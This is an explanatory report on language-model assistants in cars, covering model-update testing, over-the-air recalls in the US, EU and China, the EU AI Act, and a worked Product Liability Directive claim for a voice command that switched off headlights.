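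It is remarkable that an off-the-shelf model can complete the course. Walford (2026), in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain't Waymo*, points out that companies such as Waymo use systems built for driving and trained on enormous amounts of driving data. But each model had only one series of attempts, on one course at low speed, and the steering hardware made sharp corrections impossible, so the ranking could change if the test were repeated.

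### Cabin functions and driving

Neither experiment is evidence against letting a language model adjust the heating. A request to close a window can wait three seconds, the window's controller can reject it, and software can read the window's final position. Steering needs a new decision many times a second, and the car keeps moving while the model computes a response. At 50 km/h, it would travel 68 metres during Astra's 4.9-second delay.

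Whether a function counts as part of driving depends on how it affects driving. Headlights and wipers count, even if the driver controls them through the same assistant as the radio. "Stop here please" is a driving request too. A language model could reasonably pass it on, but a system built for driving should decide where the car can stop, and the driver needs a brake pedal that works regardless of what either system does.

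### Testing after the sale

A safety argument written when a car is built covers the model version that the carmaker tested. The car may stay on the road for 15 years, and few AI companies will keep one model version running that long. The carmaker can agree with its supplier on a fixed version and on notice before any change, but it will eventually have to test a successor.

A regression test repeats old tests on a new version to find out what has stopped working. Suppose an assistant handled 950 of 1,000 test commands correctly before an update and handles 960 afterwards. Although the total rose, the update may have fixed 40 commands and broken 30 others, including "headlights on". Testers therefore have to compare the results command by command and try each command several times.

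Rerunning the safety tests would take about 16 hours at three seconds per request, or less if several run at once. This assumes ten phrasings for each of the 189 combinations of acting tool and vehicle state counted earlier, with each phrasing tried ten times, for a total of 18,900 requests. The maker should also rerun the tests for the interlocks.

A maker can send an update to a small share of its cars first, watch for errors and keep the previous version ready to restore. United Nations Regulation No. 156, which applies to new cars in the EU, requires carmakers to run a certified system for managing software updates. They must check whether an update affects anything the authorities approved and make sure that a failed update leaves the car safe. A model on a remote server is harder to fit into this system because it can change without any change to the software in the car.

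### When an update is a recall

Lynk & Co fixed the headlight fault within about a day by sending an update. According to an AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page, the company did not formally recall the cars, and some experts thought it should have. A recall puts the defect on a public record and lets an authority check that the fix works and reached every car, so the label matters even if owners who get a free overnight repair don't care about it.

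In the United States, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires a carmaker that finds a safety defect to notify the road-safety agency NHTSA and the owners and to repair the car free of charge, even if the repair is a software update. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over the controls of its Autopilot system and issued the fix as an over-the-air update. Two years earlier, NHTSA had asked Tesla why it had changed Autopilot through an update without filing a recall. An update to fix headlights that go out at highway speed would almost certainly require a recall, but one that improves restaurant search would not.

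EU law has separate recall rules for cars and most other products. A carmaker whose vehicle poses a serious risk must correct the problem immediately and inform the authority that approved the vehicle. National authorities treat software repairs as recalls, as Germany's motor authority did in 2022 for a fault in Teslas' automatic emergency call system. For smart speakers and most other home products, the General Product Safety Regulation defines a recall as a measure to get the product back from the consumer. Under that definition, a remote repair is a corrective measure but not a recall, though the maker may still have to warn owners and authorities.

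China also lets carmakers carry out recalls through software updates. In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled more than 110,000 SU7 cars over their assisted driving on highways and repaired them with new software. Chinese rules require a maker that uses an update to remove a safety defect to file it as a recall. In February 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the State Administration for Market Regulation tightened the rules for approvals, recalls and updates of connected cars. Companies have to register their software upgrades, according to Caixin Global's summary. A mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496, began to apply to newly approved models in January 2026. It is up to the Chinese authorities to decide whether the Z20's fault was legally a defect, and the speed of the repair doesn't settle that.

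### Which assistants the AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest requirements, such as risk management, record keeping and human oversight, for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit and border control, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside inspection.

An assistant that plays music, answers questions, sets the cabin temperature or dims the lights at home is normally neither a safety component nor a listed use. A model that performs a safety function in a gas boiler could be a safety component. The list includes systems that recognise emotions, so a car that infers anger or sadness from the driver's voice might carry heavier duties than one that opens the windows, which is odd if the aim is to prevent accidents.

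The Act's detailed duties don't apply directly to a model in a vehicle, even if the model is a safety component. The European Commission has to take those duties into account when it writes new rules for approving vehicles, so they will bind carmakers only through those rules, if at all.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

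Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models to tell businesses building on those models what the models can and can't do. This helps a carmaker that relies on another company's model, but it doesn't entitle the carmaker to the training data or let it block changes to the model.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Safety rules are supposed to prevent harm, and liability law decides who pays for it afterwards. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and keeps their main principle that a maker pays for damage caused by its defective product even if the maker wasn't careless. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. The new rules cover products placed on the market after that date, so two identical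 cars could fall under different rules.

Software now counts as a product, whether it runs in the car or on a server. The explanatory part of the Directive lists voice assistants among the digital services that count as components of a product if they are within the manufacturer's control. A service is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplies it or agrees to someone else supplying it. Making a connection technically possible isn't enough. A carmaker may well be liable for a built-in assistant, then, but not for every assistant that a driver brings on a phone.

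Updates extend the maker's responsibility. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from an update, a connected service or a missing safety update within its control. A product that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection can also be defective. Claims expire ten years after the product reached the market, but an update that counts as a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. Replacing a simple assistant with a language model might qualify if it creates a hazard that the maker's original risk assessment didn't foresee.

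The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be nearly impossible if it meant explaining how a language model works internally, so the Directive eases the burden of proof. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, such as the record of tool calls, and presumes a defect if the maker doesn't comply. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely for the court to presume it. The maker can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

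The Directive covers only injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so many failures of assistants fall outside it. A phone's owner could have a claim if an agent deleted family photos that weren't backed up, but not if it ordered 40 unwanted lattes, because a purely financial loss doesn't count. Google's terms make users responsible for unexpected purchases, and ordinary contract and consumer law would decide whether that term is enforceable. A contract can't take away an injured person's claim for damage that the Directive covers.

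Liability is less clear when an assistant gives dangerous advice, as BMW's CarExpert did about a warning light, and courts will have to settle the question. Software is a product, but the European Union states that information is not. A maker could argue that the driver acted only on information. A claimant would answer that the software produced the information and that the car presented it as operating instructions.

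### The headlight crash as a claim

Suppose an importer brings a car like the Z20 to the EU in 2027. Its language model comes from an outside company, and the same crash happens. This time the driver breaks a wrist, causing €20,000 in compensable losses. The crash also destroys a private laptop worth €1,500, and repairs to the car cost €15,000.

The driver should have little trouble showing a defect. The test is the safety the public is entitled to expect, and few people expect a remark about a reading light to turn off the headlights on a dark motorway. The failure is close to what the Directive calls an obvious malfunction, so a court could presume the defect without asking which part of the software failed. A warning in the manual that voice control may make mistakes wouldn't make the car safe. The later update wouldn't prove a defect by itself, though the court could take it into account.

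Causation is also fairly simple. Once the driver has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind, as sudden darkness surely does when a car hits a guardrail. The carmaker could try to rebut this with data from the car, for example by showing that the driver was asleep. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of knowledge at the time, but that would be a poor defence because other cars already blocked the same command in 2026.

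The driver can claim the whole €21,500 for the wrist and the laptop from the carmaker, which is liable for defective components as well as for its own work. If the carmaker is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. The driver can also sue the model's supplier, but only if the model was defective and made the car defective. The supplier would reply that every language model misreads some sentences, and that the car was dangerous because its maker had left out an interlock. That defence looks strong, because a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the finished product.

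If the court finds both companies liable, the driver can collect the full amount from either, and the two then divide it between themselves. A carmaker with a favorable contract may recover part of the money from the supplier. However, the Directive allows a carmaker to give up that right for software supplied by a small company, and it may have done so.

The driver's own fault can reduce the sum. If the court decides that driving too fast contributed 20%, the driver receives €17,200. Failing to install an update that would have prevented the crash could also reduce it. A command given by a passenger normally wouldn't, because the Directive doesn't let a maker pay less because of a third person's act. A command given by a child might, since the fault of someone the driver is responsible for can count against the driver. The maker would still have to explain why it didn't expect children to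 give the car commands.

The driver can't recover the €15,000 for the car under the Directive, which excludes damage to the defective product itself. The driver would have to rely on the seller's warranty, other national law or insurance. The guardrail's owner is probably a public authority, which couldn't claim under the Directive either, because only natural persons can. In the real crash nobody was hurt and the reports mention damage only to the car and the guardrail, so on those facts the driver would have had no claim under the Directive.
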